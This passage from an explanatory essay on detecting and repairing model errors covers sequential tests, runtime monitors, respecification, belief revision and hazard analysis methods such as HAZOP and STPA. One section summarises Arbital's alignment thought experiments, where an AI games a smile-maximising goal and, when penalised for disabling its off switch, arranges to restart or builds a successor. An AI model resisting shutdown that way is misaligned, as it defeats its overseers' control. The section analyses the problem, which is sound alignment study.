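| Beam formula, readings below 10 tonnes | 0 | No number is enough |
| A small error | 0.01 | 690 |
| Beam formula, readings at 11 tonnes | 0.5 | 14 |
| Two outcomes modelled as one normal curve | 1.61 | 4 or 5 |
| Beam formula, readings at 12 tonnes | 8 | 1 |

Small errors take much longer to detect than large ones. If the predicted and true distributions are normal with the same spread, halving the gap between their means quadruples the detection time. Requiring stronger evidence has a comparatively small effect. Cutting the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the detection time.

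In practice nobody knows the true distribution. One solution is to run the test against many candidates at once and average their likelihood ratios. With 1,000 candidates, the right one carries only a thousandth of the weight, so its ratio has to grow a thousand times larger. At D = 0.01 this raises the wait from about 690 observations to about 1,380. If the truth is not among the candidates, the evidence for each candidate r grows by only

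$$D_{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P) - D_{KL}(P^* \,\|\, R)$$

per observation. If no candidate is closer to the truth than the model is, the alarm may never come.

Another solution is to learn the true distribution from the incoming data, but *E-detectors* (2022) notes that this may take a long history of observations. Agrawal and colleagues show that when the possible errors include ones arbitrarily close to the model, the wait for detection must grow slightly faster than 1/D as the errors get smaller.

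A model may also be accurate at first and become wrong later, as when a machine wears out. The KL divergence again determines the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms, according to the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021). If the operator wants a small chance of ever having a false alarm, detection takes longer the later the change comes. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves this even for detectors built with full knowledge of the distributions before and after the change. If occasional false alarms are acceptable, detectors can avoid this increase in delay.

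*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that when both distributions are unknown, the detection delay of standard methods can grow with the square root of the average time between false alarms. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer would then make the delay ten times longer. The paper's new methods approach the best possible rate in large samples. At that rate, the same reduction in false alarms adds about 460 observations to the delay when D = 0.01.

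### When the first sign is the accident

Errors about rare events are harder to detect. Suppose a model puts the chance of a collapse at one in a million per use, and the true chance is one in 10,000. The two distributions are nearly identical, so D is only about 0.00036. Even the ideal test would need about 19,000 uses, including about two collapses. More efficient statistics cannot help, because the collapses are the only evidence against the model. Until the first collapse, each safe use is slight evidence for the model.

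A single collapse refutes a model that treats collapse as impossible, but by then the accident has happened. Engineers could get an earlier warning by measuring something that departs from the model's predictions before the beam collapses, such as how far it sags during every lift. At 11 tonnes, the extra millimetre of sag beyond the prediction does no harm, and about 14 readings would reveal the error before anyone tried 12 tonnes and jammed the crane.

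*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, recommends recording near misses, repeated retries, unexpected stops and tasks that succeeded in an unsafe way. It cautions that a clean record may only reflect light use, careful operators, poor reporting or luck. Some errors give no usable warning. In a long task, an early mistake may show only after the robot has touched something or lost most of its ways to recover.

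A failure may come without early signs. If a beam behaved perfectly up to 10 tonnes and then snapped at 11, the engineers would have no early signs to record.

### Monitoring assumptions during use

The engineers could also fit the crane with a sensor that sounds an alarm at any load above the tested 10 tonnes, even if nobody knows how the beam behaves there. This is runtime monitoring, which means checking whether the assumptions behind a system still hold while it is in use. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests monitoring things such as how close people are, the state of the sensors, communication delays, and how much the current situation differs from the training data. Gradual trends can matter as much as sudden violations. A robot that has to replan more and more often may be losing its safety margin, even if it has not yet failed.

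A monitor observes only part of the system, and only what has happened so far, so Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives it three possible verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. If the requirement is that no error ever occurs, an observed error makes the verdict false. A long record without errors leaves it inconclusive, because an error could still occur. The verdict becomes true only if the monitor observes something that rules out all future errors.

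Hidden faults can also delay detection or make it impossible. In one of Bollig's examples, a fault always produces a visible signal two steps later. In another, the signal always appears eventually, but there is no limit on how long it can take. If a faulty system and a healthy one produce exactly the same observations, no monitor can distinguish them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that some properties take too long to compute while the system is running.

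Many monitors estimate a risk instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The monitor estimates the probability that the plane will come too close to a vehicle, and raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but causes more needless aborted landings. Even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk, because it has to infer the vehicles' positions from noisy camera images.

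Skurka and colleagues give the monitor a range for each probability in its model of the traffic, and it reports the highest risk consistent with those ranges. They prove that its estimate is never below the ideal monitor's if the true probabilities lie within the ranges. They also assume that the designers know which states the system can be in and which changes between them are possible. The monitor therefore depends on its own system model, which can also be misspecified. If the designers never considered that a vehicle might reverse, the monitor could underestimate the risk from one that does. The crane's load sensor is less exposed to this problem because it checks a simple limit without making predictions.

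An alarm allows a safe response only if the time needed to detect the problem and respond to it is shorter than the time until harm occurs. At one reading per second, 690 observations take eleven and a half minutes, which may be fast enough for a slowly overheating motor but not for a plane about to land. Taking readings more often helps only if each one adds new information, since the formula assumes independent observations. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that designers set a required response and a deadline for every condition they monitor, and that automatic protection handle collisions and falls, which happen too fast for people to react.

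Responding to an alarm may take time. A robot that is balancing or holding a heavy object can't safely switch off at once, so its alarm has to come early enough for it to steady itself or put the object down.

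## Repairing the model once an error has shown

An alarm or an accident shows that something is wrong, but not what. In the case of the jammed crane, the engineers had predicted that the beam would sag 12 millimetres under 12 tonnes, but they measured 16 millimetres. The prediction depended on the beam formula and on assumptions about the scale that weighed the load, the gauge that measured the sag, and the condition of the beam and its supports. The measurement shows only that the formula or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis in isolation.

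### Narrowing down the suspects

The engineers can make progress by finding a test for which the suspects predict different results. Lifting 10 tonnes again is one such test.

| Suspect | What would explain 16 mm at 12 tonnes | Predicted reading at 10 tonnes (mm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | It shows three-quarters of the true load | 13.3 |
| Gauge | It reads a third too high | 13.3 |
| Beam | It has lost a quarter of its stiffness | 13.3 |
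| Supports | They have sunk by 4 mm | 14 |
| Formula | It fails above 10 tonnes | 10 |

A reading of 10 millimetres would leave the formula as the only possible cause of the error. A reading of 13.3 millimetres would rule out the formula and leave three other possible causes, which the engineers could tell apart by weighing the load on another scale and measuring the sag with another gauge.

This test also relies on assumptions. The gauge might be accurate up to 10 millimetres but misread anything larger, in which case it would pass at 10 tonnes and still have caused the discrepancy at 12. If the engineers repeated the 12-tonne lift with a gauge of a different design and again read 16 millimetres, they could defend the formula only by assuming that two different instruments were wrong by the same amount. Further tests never prove which assumption failed, but they can make the alternatives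 very implausible.

Statistical tests have the same difficulty. Spanos, in *Modeling vs. Inference in frequentist statistics*, treats every misspecification test as a test of all the model's assumptions together, even if it targets only one. In one example, Spanos fitted the simple normal model to a series of readings that rose and fell in irregular cycles, and tried to predict the residuals. Time trends did not help, but the previous reading had a coefficient of 0.583, almost seven standard errors from zero, which suggested that the false assumption was independence.

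### Patching and respecifying

A patch keeps a model's structure and adjusts its results, while respecification replaces the structure. Spanos calculates that with 100 readings and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them about 21% of the time. A patch that doubled the margin of error would bring the rate back to about 5%. But the patched model would still predict the overall average, about 3.2, for every new reading, even though neighbouring readings are correlated.

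Spanos instead respecified the model so that each reading depends on the one before:

$$x_t = 1.331 + 0.584\,x_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

After a reading of 5, this model predicts 4.25. The patch is good enough for someone who wants only the average, but it ignores information that would help predict the next reading. Spanos's general objection to patching is that a failed assumption reveals a pattern the model has missed, so the modeller should choose a model that accounts for it.

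Some patches also add a new error. Suppose a firm predicts each day's sales from that day's advertising, and its errors carry over from one day to the next. A common patch assumes that each error is a fixed fraction ρ of the previous day's error plus fresh noise. If β is the effect of advertising, this amounts to

$$\text{sales}_t = c + \beta\,\text{ads}_t - \rho\beta\,\text{ads}_{t-1} + \rho\,\text{sales}_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

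The patch fixes the coefficient on yesterday's advertising at −ρβ, so if β is 2 and ρ is 0.5, the coefficient has to be −1. This assumes that advertising affects sales only on the same day. If customers keep responding for several days, the true coefficient might be zero. In that case, Spanos points out, both the original and the patched estimates of β can stay wrong however much data the firm collects. A respecified model would estimate the coefficient on yesterday's advertising from the data. The carry-over in the errors did not by itself justify this particular form of dependence.

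### Testing a repair on new data

Once the engineers blame the beam formula, they still have to choose a replacement. Each of these three candidates agrees with the old readings up to 10 tonnes and with the new reading at 12 tonnes.

| Formula for loads above 10 tonnes | 12 tonnes | 13 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old prediction plus a third | 16 | 17.3 | 20 |
| 10 mm, plus 3 mm for each extra tonne | 16 | 19 | 25 |
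| x + (x − 10)² | 16 | 22 | 40 |

The engineers chose all three formulas to match the reading of 16, so matching it is not evidence for any of them. A test at 13 tonnes would provide evidence, because each formula could fail it. Only the last formula gives the true deflection.

The risk of a false success grows with the number of repairs someone tries. If 20 useless repairs each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If a useless repair that passed is tested again on new data, it has only a 5% chance of passing again.

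*When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) reports a large-scale test of a procedure that compared up to twelve forecasting models on the latest twelve months of data and switched to the best one if its lead was large enough. This lead was biased upwards because it was measured on the same twelve months used to select the model. In forecasts for the following three months, the newly chosen models had an average scaled error of 0.714, compared with 0.687 for the models that would have been used under a fixed schedule.

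Spanos checked the respecified model against the same readings that had shown the old one was wrong. It passed a check that could have revealed other broken assumptions, though new readings would have been a harder test.

### Adding a possibility that was not on the list

The engineers' list of possible causes included the right one, but sometimes nobody has considered the true cause. Karni and Vierø (2010) recall in *Reverse Bayesianism* that French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and about the disease, but gave no credence to a link between them. Bayes' rule cannot correct this kind of error, because it never raises a probability of zero.

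Karni and Vierø propose a rule for such discoveries. If P gives the probabilities before the discovery and P⁺ those after it, any two old possibilities A and B should keep their ratio:

$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose the engineers had assigned a probability of 0.6 to an overload having jammed the crane, 0.3 to a motor fault and 0.1 to a dragging brake. Someone then suggests that the beam sagged and trapped the wheels. If the engineers give this new cause a probability of 0.2, the old probabilities shrink proportionally, to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. If they later ruled out the new cause, ordinary Bayesian updating would restore the original figures, hence the name "reverse Bayesianism".

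The rule follows from assumptions about rational choice. The most important is that if two bets pay the same in every newly discovered case, the discovery should not change which one a person prefers. But the rule does not determine the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine the starting probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but the engineers still need the number, because an overload remains the most likely cause at 0.2 and the sagging beam would replace it at 0.5.

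#### Mahtani's counterexamples

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives two cases that look identical to the rule but call for different answers. In one, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You think the landlord and Bob are equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the other case, you are about to see a fair coin tossed and believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If the new possibility gets 0.2 in each case, the sensible probabilities are:

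| Case | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The rule permits neither answer. Before the discovery, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had the same probability, so the rule keeps them equal, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. It likewise keeps "tails" and "lion" equal, which leaves none for Stonehenge. No other formula that uses only the earlier probabilities can solve the problem, because those probabilities were the same in both cases.

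Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object to the rule on other grounds. In one example, a man's partner says she has to work late, and he then sees her enter his best friend's house. He concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him, and an affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship. Steele and Stefánsson reject the possible defence that he first became aware of the party and then, in a separate step, learned something from it, because they think nothing prompts the second step. They conclude that the rule suits only discoveries that don't affect how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other.

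Mahtani examines a formal version of this restriction from their earlier work, which preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two possibilities if a new possibility excludes both. This works for the singer, because another tenant's singing excludes both Bob and the landlord. But Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, so those two would have to stay equally likely, and a fair coin would end up with a 40% chance of heads. Mahtani acknowledges that the restriction was not meant for cases like these.

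#### What the old probabilities were about

Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. For example, a first-time guest in what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished. These attitudes and any new evidence would then determine how the probabilities change. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson also argues that orthodox Bayesianism needs no new rule, because becoming aware of something means dividing the existing possibilities more finely.

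Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani with a two-stage process in which a person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their probabilities to it. If the old "tenant" corresponds to Bob in the new set, the ratio between the probabilities of Bob and the landlord stays the same. If the old "lion" corresponds to tails, the ratio between the probabilities of heads and tails stays the same. This gives the right answer in both cases, but it depends mostly on deciding which old possibility corresponds to which new one.

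When engineers add a newly discovered fault to a model, which of the old probabilities they should reduce can depend on where those probabilities came from. Suppose a worn gear is the only mechanical fault they know of, and they give it a probability of 0.5. If that figure comes from records showing that half of all jams are mechanical, the probability of a newly discovered mechanical fault should be taken from the gear's alone. If it comes from inspections of the gear itself, the new fault should lower the probabilities of the other causes as well.

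Repair is also harder when the old probabilities were in doubt. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, considers a person who acts on whichever view of the odds seems most likely to be right. Suppose the person is 90% confident that two outcomes are equally likely and 10% confident that one is twice as likely as the other. A discovery then divides both outcomes into finer ones. If there are ten equally plausible ways to extend the favoured view and only one to extend its rival, each of the ten gets 9% and the rival keeps its 10%. The person switches to the rival view, even though the discovery provided no evidence for it. Someone who averaged over the views would not switch.

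Experiments suggest that people follow the rule in some conditions. In *Revising Beliefs in Light of the Unforeseen*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues found no systematic departure from it when the changed situation kept elements of the old one. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), reports that people eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one if a change of regime was possible.

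### When one repair leads to another

A repair can remove one failure and lead directly to a similar one if a person or program is looking for the best-scoring option under the model. Suppose a program chooses the lightest beam that passes a strength model that leaves out wind. It chooses a beam 20 millimetres thick, which sways dangerously. If the engineers ban that thickness, the program chooses 21 millimetres, because that is now the lightest design that passes.

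Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an article on AI alignment, applies this argument to advanced AI. In its main example, programmers want to make people happy and build an AI to maximize smiling. The AI proposes to pin people's lips into smiles. When the programmers change the goal to the brain states that normally produce smiles, the AI proposes heroin. When they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes genetic changes that would make the body produce more of its own opiates. Each patch blocks one plan, but the stated goal is still much simpler than what the programmers want, so the next-best plan fails for much the same reason.

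Patches can also fail because some strategies are useful for almost any goal. An AI that is shut down can't pursue its goal, so if the programmers penalize it for disabling its off switch, it may arrange to restart after a shutdown. If they penalize that too, it may build another system to carry on its work.

These are thought experiments, and the argument holds only if the search is powerful enough to find the remaining errors and many options exploit them. If a 30-millimetre plate is safe and thickness is the only choice, ten bans are enough. But if the program can vary six features with ten settings each, there are a million designs, too many to ban one at a time. The crane's formula is different because nobody is searching for loads at which it fails.

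Repairs converge when they add the structure the model lacked. Adding wind to the strength model would rule out all the swaying designs at once. Arbital's example is a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. Early AI researchers tried to capture such reasoning with logical rules and had to keep adding special cases. A causal model needs only the two causes and their common effect. If burglaries and earthquakes happen independently, each on one day in a thousand, and either always sets off the alarm, an alarm makes a burglary about 50% likely. News of an earthquake lowers that to one in a thousand, with no special rule.

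It is less clear whether human goals have such a compact structure. Arbital argues that they have many independent parts, so getting one right helps little with the others, but adds that a patch-resistant problem may still be solvable. The programmers in the example also write the goal by hand, whereas a system that learns from many human judgments has more information, although Dragan's stolen reservation shows that those judgments can mislead it too.

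### When respecification is worth its cost

Even a successful repair may cost more than it saves. Katz treats respecification as a maintenance decision and measures the evidence against the model in use by its "specification debt":

$$D = -\log \pi$$

Here π is the current probability that the model is the right one among a fixed list of candidates. The debt is zero when π is 1, and grows as the data make the other candidates more probable.

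Suppose that using the wrong model costs an avoidable c per period for K periods, and that respecifying costs R. If every rival differs enough to matter, the expected saving is (1 − π)Kc, so respecification pays when

$$D > -\log\left(1 - \frac{R}{Kc}\right)$$

For a wrong model that costs $500 a month over a year, the thresholds are:

| Cost of respecifying | Debt needed | Probability of the current model at that point |
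| --- | --- | --- |
| $600 | 0.11 | 90% |
| $3,000 | 0.69 | 50% |
| $5,400 | 2.30 | 10% |
| $6,000 or more | Never worthwhile | – |

In practice, some rival models make almost the same predictions as the current one, and crossing the threshold then shows only that respecifying the model might be worthwhile. A more serious limitation is that the debt, like Bayesian updating in general, compares the current model only with others on the list, so a bad model can have almost no debt. Katz therefore recommends that forecasters whose choice of models is open-ended compare prediction errors instead.

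Katz tested several maintenance policies on 47,982 monthly data series, using variants of exponential smoothing, a forecasting method that gives recent observations more weight. Choosing the variant once and then updating only its parameters gave errors 0.87% larger than choosing again every month, but took 6% of the computing time. Choosing again every eight months reduced the difference to 0.06%. For these series, frequent respecification improved accuracy too little to justify the extra computing time.

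Evidence of poor predictions did help in deciding when to look for a new model. The policy that switched to the model with the best recent predictions had done badly at three months. Katz also tested a policy that used the same evidence only to decide when to search and chose the replacement by a standard selection criterion. It did slightly better than a comparable fixed schedule at every forecast length from 3 to 18 months.

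In simulations where the process drifted while the model's form stayed fixed, an approximation of specification debt was a poor guide to the model's forecast errors, with a correlation of only 0.03. The gap in recent predictive accuracy between the model and its best rival had a correlation of 0.34. Katz's explanation is that with only 36 observations, the approximation often favours a model that has fitted the noise.

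All the candidates in this test came from one family, so the test provides little evidence about repairs that add a new kind of structure. Katz would reserve such repairs for failures that recur, have a diagnosable cause and have serious enough consequences to matter. In further simulations, the best policy depended on what had caused the errors. After an abrupt and lasting change, rebuilding the model at once worked best. After outliers or a temporary disturbance, policies that rarely changed the model did better. After only one large error, a forecaster may not be able to tell which of these has happened.

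## Searching for model errors before deployment, and how many are found

All of these repairs began with a failed prediction, whereas hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, takes place before deployment. According to *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009), US regulations have required it for certain processes involving highly hazardous chemicals since the early 1990s. Analysts look for dangers rather than errors in formulas, but their search may still uncover a wrong formula, because a wrong formula usually does harm by leading people to allow something dangerous.

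Suppose the crane's engineers carry out a hazard analysis before its first lift. The crane rolls along the beam on wheels, which jam if the beam sags more than 15 millimetres. A sensor weighs the load, and a controller stops the hoist if it exceeds 12 tonnes. The engineers chose this limit because their formula predicts a sag of 12 millimetres at 12 tonnes, but the beam actually sags 16 millimetres under that load.

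### Three methods applied to the crane

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, grew out of work at the chemical company ICI in 1963, according to Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, describes the procedure. Analysts divide the system into sections and combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow or pressure. Each combination is a deviation from normal operation. A team with varied expertise then works out what each deviation could lead to, what could cause it, and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. For the crane, the worksheet might include these entries:

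| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lifting | The motor fails | The load stays on the ground | None needed |
| More load | The operator attaches 14 tonnes | The beam sags too far and the wheels jam | The controller stops the hoist |
| More sag | The beam is weak or its supports have sunk | The wheels jam | None |
| Reverse movement | The brake slips | The load falls | A second brake |

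The team could easily miss the formula error when discussing "more load", because the controller already prevents loads above 12 tonnes. Discussing "more sag" is more promising, because the team has to consider how the beam could sag too far under a permitted load. A wrong formula is one possible cause, but someone on the team still has to think of it.

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component could fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. The crane's motor could stop, its brake could slip, and its load sensor could read low, which would let the hoist lift 14 tonnes. This list is useful, but it probably would not lead the engineers to the formula, because at 12 tonnes the crane jams even though the beam, the sensor and the controller all work as designed.

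Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that accidents without a failed component have become more important as systems have come to depend on software. Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis or STPA, treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, sets out four steps:

1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
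2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because it is dangerous in the circumstances, because its timing or order is wrong, or because it lasts too long or ends too soon.
4. Work out what could lead to each unsafe action.

One unsafe action for the crane is "the controller lets the hoist lift a load that bends the beam beyond 15 millimetres". In STPA's fourth step, the analysts consider how a controller's process model, its representation of the thing it controls, could differ from reality. The crane controller's model includes the 12-tonne limit, so the engineers would have to consider where that number came from. STPA therefore leads to the formula more directly than HAZOP or FMEA does, although the engineers could still decide that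 the formula is reliable.

Leveson supports the method with a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP that produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The team had not identified that a seal-gas valve needed to close when another unit, the methanator, shut down. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire and had only design information from before the opening found the problem. It had fewer than half as many people as the HAZOP team and took less than half the time.

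Keeping the accident secret made this a fair test of whether STPA could find the problem. The comparison with HAZOP was less fair, because the HAZOP team had already missed the cause of the fire, so STPA could not do worse on that point. The test also covered only one plant, and Leveson, who created STPA, has an interest in the result. Teikari had reported encouraging results from STPA in 2014, but wanted more independent experience with it.

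### Listing the assumptions

Engineers can also look for model errors directly by writing down everything a safety claim depends on. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, survey this practice in research on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical equipment. They express the role of assumptions as

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G)$$

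Here m is the model, x is the data and other materials that went into the design, w is the real system, and e is its environment. The symbol u stands for all four together, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The formula means that if the guarantee Ĝ holds for the model and the assumptions A are true, then the corresponding guarantee G holds for the real system.

For the crane, Ĝ is that no permitted load makes the beam sag more than 15 millimetres. This is true of the model, whose largest permitted sag is 12 millimetres. Whether it is true of the real beam depends on assumptions such as these:

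| Assumption | Kind | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sag equals load up to 12 tonnes | Validity of the model | Readings up to 10 tonnes |
| The load sensor is accurate | Sensing | Recent calibration |
| The supports will not sink | Physical behaviour | Ground survey |
| Nobody will disable the controller | Human behaviour | None |

In the first row, the engineers have evidence up to 10 tonnes but rely on the formula up to 12. They can either test the beam at 12 tonnes or lower the limit. To find this gap, they only need to notice that nobody has checked the formula between 10 and 12 tonnes, even if they have no reason to think it is wrong.

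A list of assumptions helps only if it includes the one that turns out to be false, and published lists cover some kinds of assumption much more than others. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 academic papers published between 2014 and 2024. They sorted the assumptions into 14 types in four categories. Modelling made up 53.8% of the labels, external constraints 19.0% and physical conditions 18.7%. Sensing and perception made up only 8.5%, even though many safety guarantees depend on a machine measuring its surroundings correctly. Assumptions about human behaviour and about the properties of neural networks were also rare. The researchers caution that page limits may explain some omissions. Engineers may check more assumptions in practice than the papers mention.

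An assumption can also become false after someone has checked it. In 2014 a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands exploded while operators were restarting it. Leveson recounts that the designers and operators believed the catalyst would not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid they used to warm the reactors. Tests had supported this for the original catalyst. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests, even though the change had led to similar incidents at other Shell sites. Leveson recommends monitoring such assumptions, in this case by checking for changes in the catalyst.

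### Estimating what two teams have missed

Analysts using these methods still can't tell how many hazards remain. They can estimate the number by having two teams analyse the same system separately and comparing the teams' lists. Biologists use the same approach, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, tag and release some animals, then count the tagged animals in a second catch.

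Suppose there are N hazards. One team finds N₁ of them, the other finds N₂, and N₁₂ appear on both lists. If the second team is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the first team found it, its share of the first team's hazards should be about the same as its share of all hazards:

$$\frac{N_{12}}{N_1} \approx \frac{N_2}{N} \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{N_1 N_2}{N_{12}}$$

If one team finds 20 hazards and the other finds 30, with 15 in common, the estimated total is 40. Together they have found 35, which leaves an estimated five that neither has found.

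*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) applied this formula to a British defence project in which two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a mobile land platform. Both worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. An independent safety auditor compared their hazard lists midway through the assessment phase. A different auditor, who had not seen the first comparison, compared them again at the end.

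| | Midway | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Hazards on at least one list | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Contractor 1's share of the estimated total | 67% | 85% |
| Contractor 2's share of the estimated total | 49% | 88% |

Midway, the formula implied that about 11 hazards were on neither list. By the end it implied about one. (The midway figures leave out some optional enhancements that the customer later abandoned. With them, the contractors had 46 and 40 hazards, 22 in common and an estimated total of 83.6.)

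The contractors had spent almost the same time on three related safety tasks (344 and 350 hours), so effort probably does not explain why their lists differed. Some hazards belonged to only one contractor's design. Others look like simple omissions. One list included excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, but neither included both. The customer told the winning contractor about some of its possible omissions, so the comparison was useful even if the estimated total was wrong.

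The estimate also depends on how the auditors matched the hazards. One contractor listed stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, while the other simply listed human error. An auditor has to decide whether these are the same hazard. If the second auditor had matched 30 hazards instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 54.7 instead of 46.9.

Even when both teams listed a hazard, they often disagreed about its severity. Of the 35 shared hazards, they rated 23 the same, seven one level apart, and three two levels apart. The other two were negligible on one list and catastrophic on the other. Some of the disagreement came from differences between the designs, one of which used more toxic materials.

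### Why agreement can be misleading

The capture–recapture formula underestimates the number of hazards when some are harder for both teams to find. Suppose a system has 100 hazards. Each team has an 80% chance of finding any one of 50 obvious hazards, and neither can find the other 50. On average, each team finds 40, with 32 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 32, or 50. The teams have found 48 hazards between them, so the estimate implies that they missed two, when they actually missed 52.

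More generally, let p and q be the two teams' average chances of finding a hazard, and let c be the covariance between those chances across hazards. The covariance is positive if hazards that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other. Then

$$\text{estimated total} \approx N \times \frac{pq}{pq + c}$$

In the example, p and q are both 0.4 and c is 0.16, so the estimate is half the true total. A third team with the same blind spots would not help, because it would find only the same 50 hazards. If the teams have different strengths, c can be negative, which makes the estimate too high. Hazards that exist in only one contractor's design have a similar effect.

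Caseley and colleagues acknowledge the problem of easy hazards. They also count the contractors' shared standard, similar techniques and comparable experience as reasons for confidence in the results. These similarities make the comparison fairer, but they also make it more likely that the contractors missed the same hazards. The estimate of 46.9 is therefore best read as the number of hazards that teams like these could find.

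A team using a different method might find other hazards. Reunanen and Suokas (1986) analysed plants with black liquor recovery boilers, which can explode and injure people. A broad initial analysis identified 13 hazards, and a detailed HAZOP then identified 41.

### Comparing the analyses with accidents

Accident records provide a check that does not depend on a second team. Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, compared parallel analyses of the same object with one another, with the results of other methods and with accident information. According to Caseley and colleagues, HAZOP found 89% of the hazards the study identified that were of the kinds HAZOP is designed to find (its coverage), and 71% of the hazards in accident reports (its validity). Validity is more relevant to whether an analysis would prevent accidents, but it leaves out hazards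 that have not yet caused one.

Results also varied between analysts. Parallel HAZOP teams agreed completely about the hazards in only one of three studies, and in one case the most experienced person found the fewest. Suokas attributed many omissions to the search procedures, which were closer to rules of thumb than to an algorithm that covers every case.

Other estimates are lower. *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reports that studies carried out after accidents commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. Suokas and Pyy (1988) found a similar proportion in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank, then judged whether HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would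 have identified the factors that contributed to each. The methods would have identified 66% of physical factors, 49% of human factors and 33% of factors in management and information, or 55% overall. Design errors and operators' misjudgments of the state of the process, both of which are failures of someone's system model, were among the hardest to identify.

These are estimates of what the methods would have found if analysts had applied them across the whole plant. The judges also knew what had happened, which could have made the contributing factors seem easier to foresee.

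Studies that compare accidents with an earlier analysis have the opposite bias, because engineers often fix the problems they find. Suppose there are 100 equally likely accident scenarios. Analysts identify 80 of them, and safeguards then eliminate 60 of those 80. That leaves 20 scenarios the analysts identified and 20 they missed, so about half of later accidents will come from scenarios they missed. A study of those accidents would find that the analysts predicted only about half of them, even though they had identified 80% of the original scenarios.

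*Results Matter* compares three actual HAZOPs in the oil and gas industry with a competing method that follows the flow through the plant and considers the failure of each part. MacGregor, who wrote the paper, promotes the competing method. The HAZOPs listed 822 possible causes of accidents, 49% as many as the 1,682 listed by the other method. A longer list is not necessarily much more useful. At the largest site, the competing method listed more than twice as many causes as the HAZOP but led to only about a third more recommendations.

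The reasons for the omissions are more informative than the totals. Two of the HAZOP teams did not consider fires. Teams assumed that valves were in the positions shown on the drawings, but nobody had checked this system model against the plant. They also assumed that considering each pump and valve failure separately covered a power cut, which can disable many of them at once. In one review, the team listed almost as many causes as the competing method in the first section but only a fifth as many in the last, perhaps because people were tired or running out of time.

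### Hazard analysis with language models

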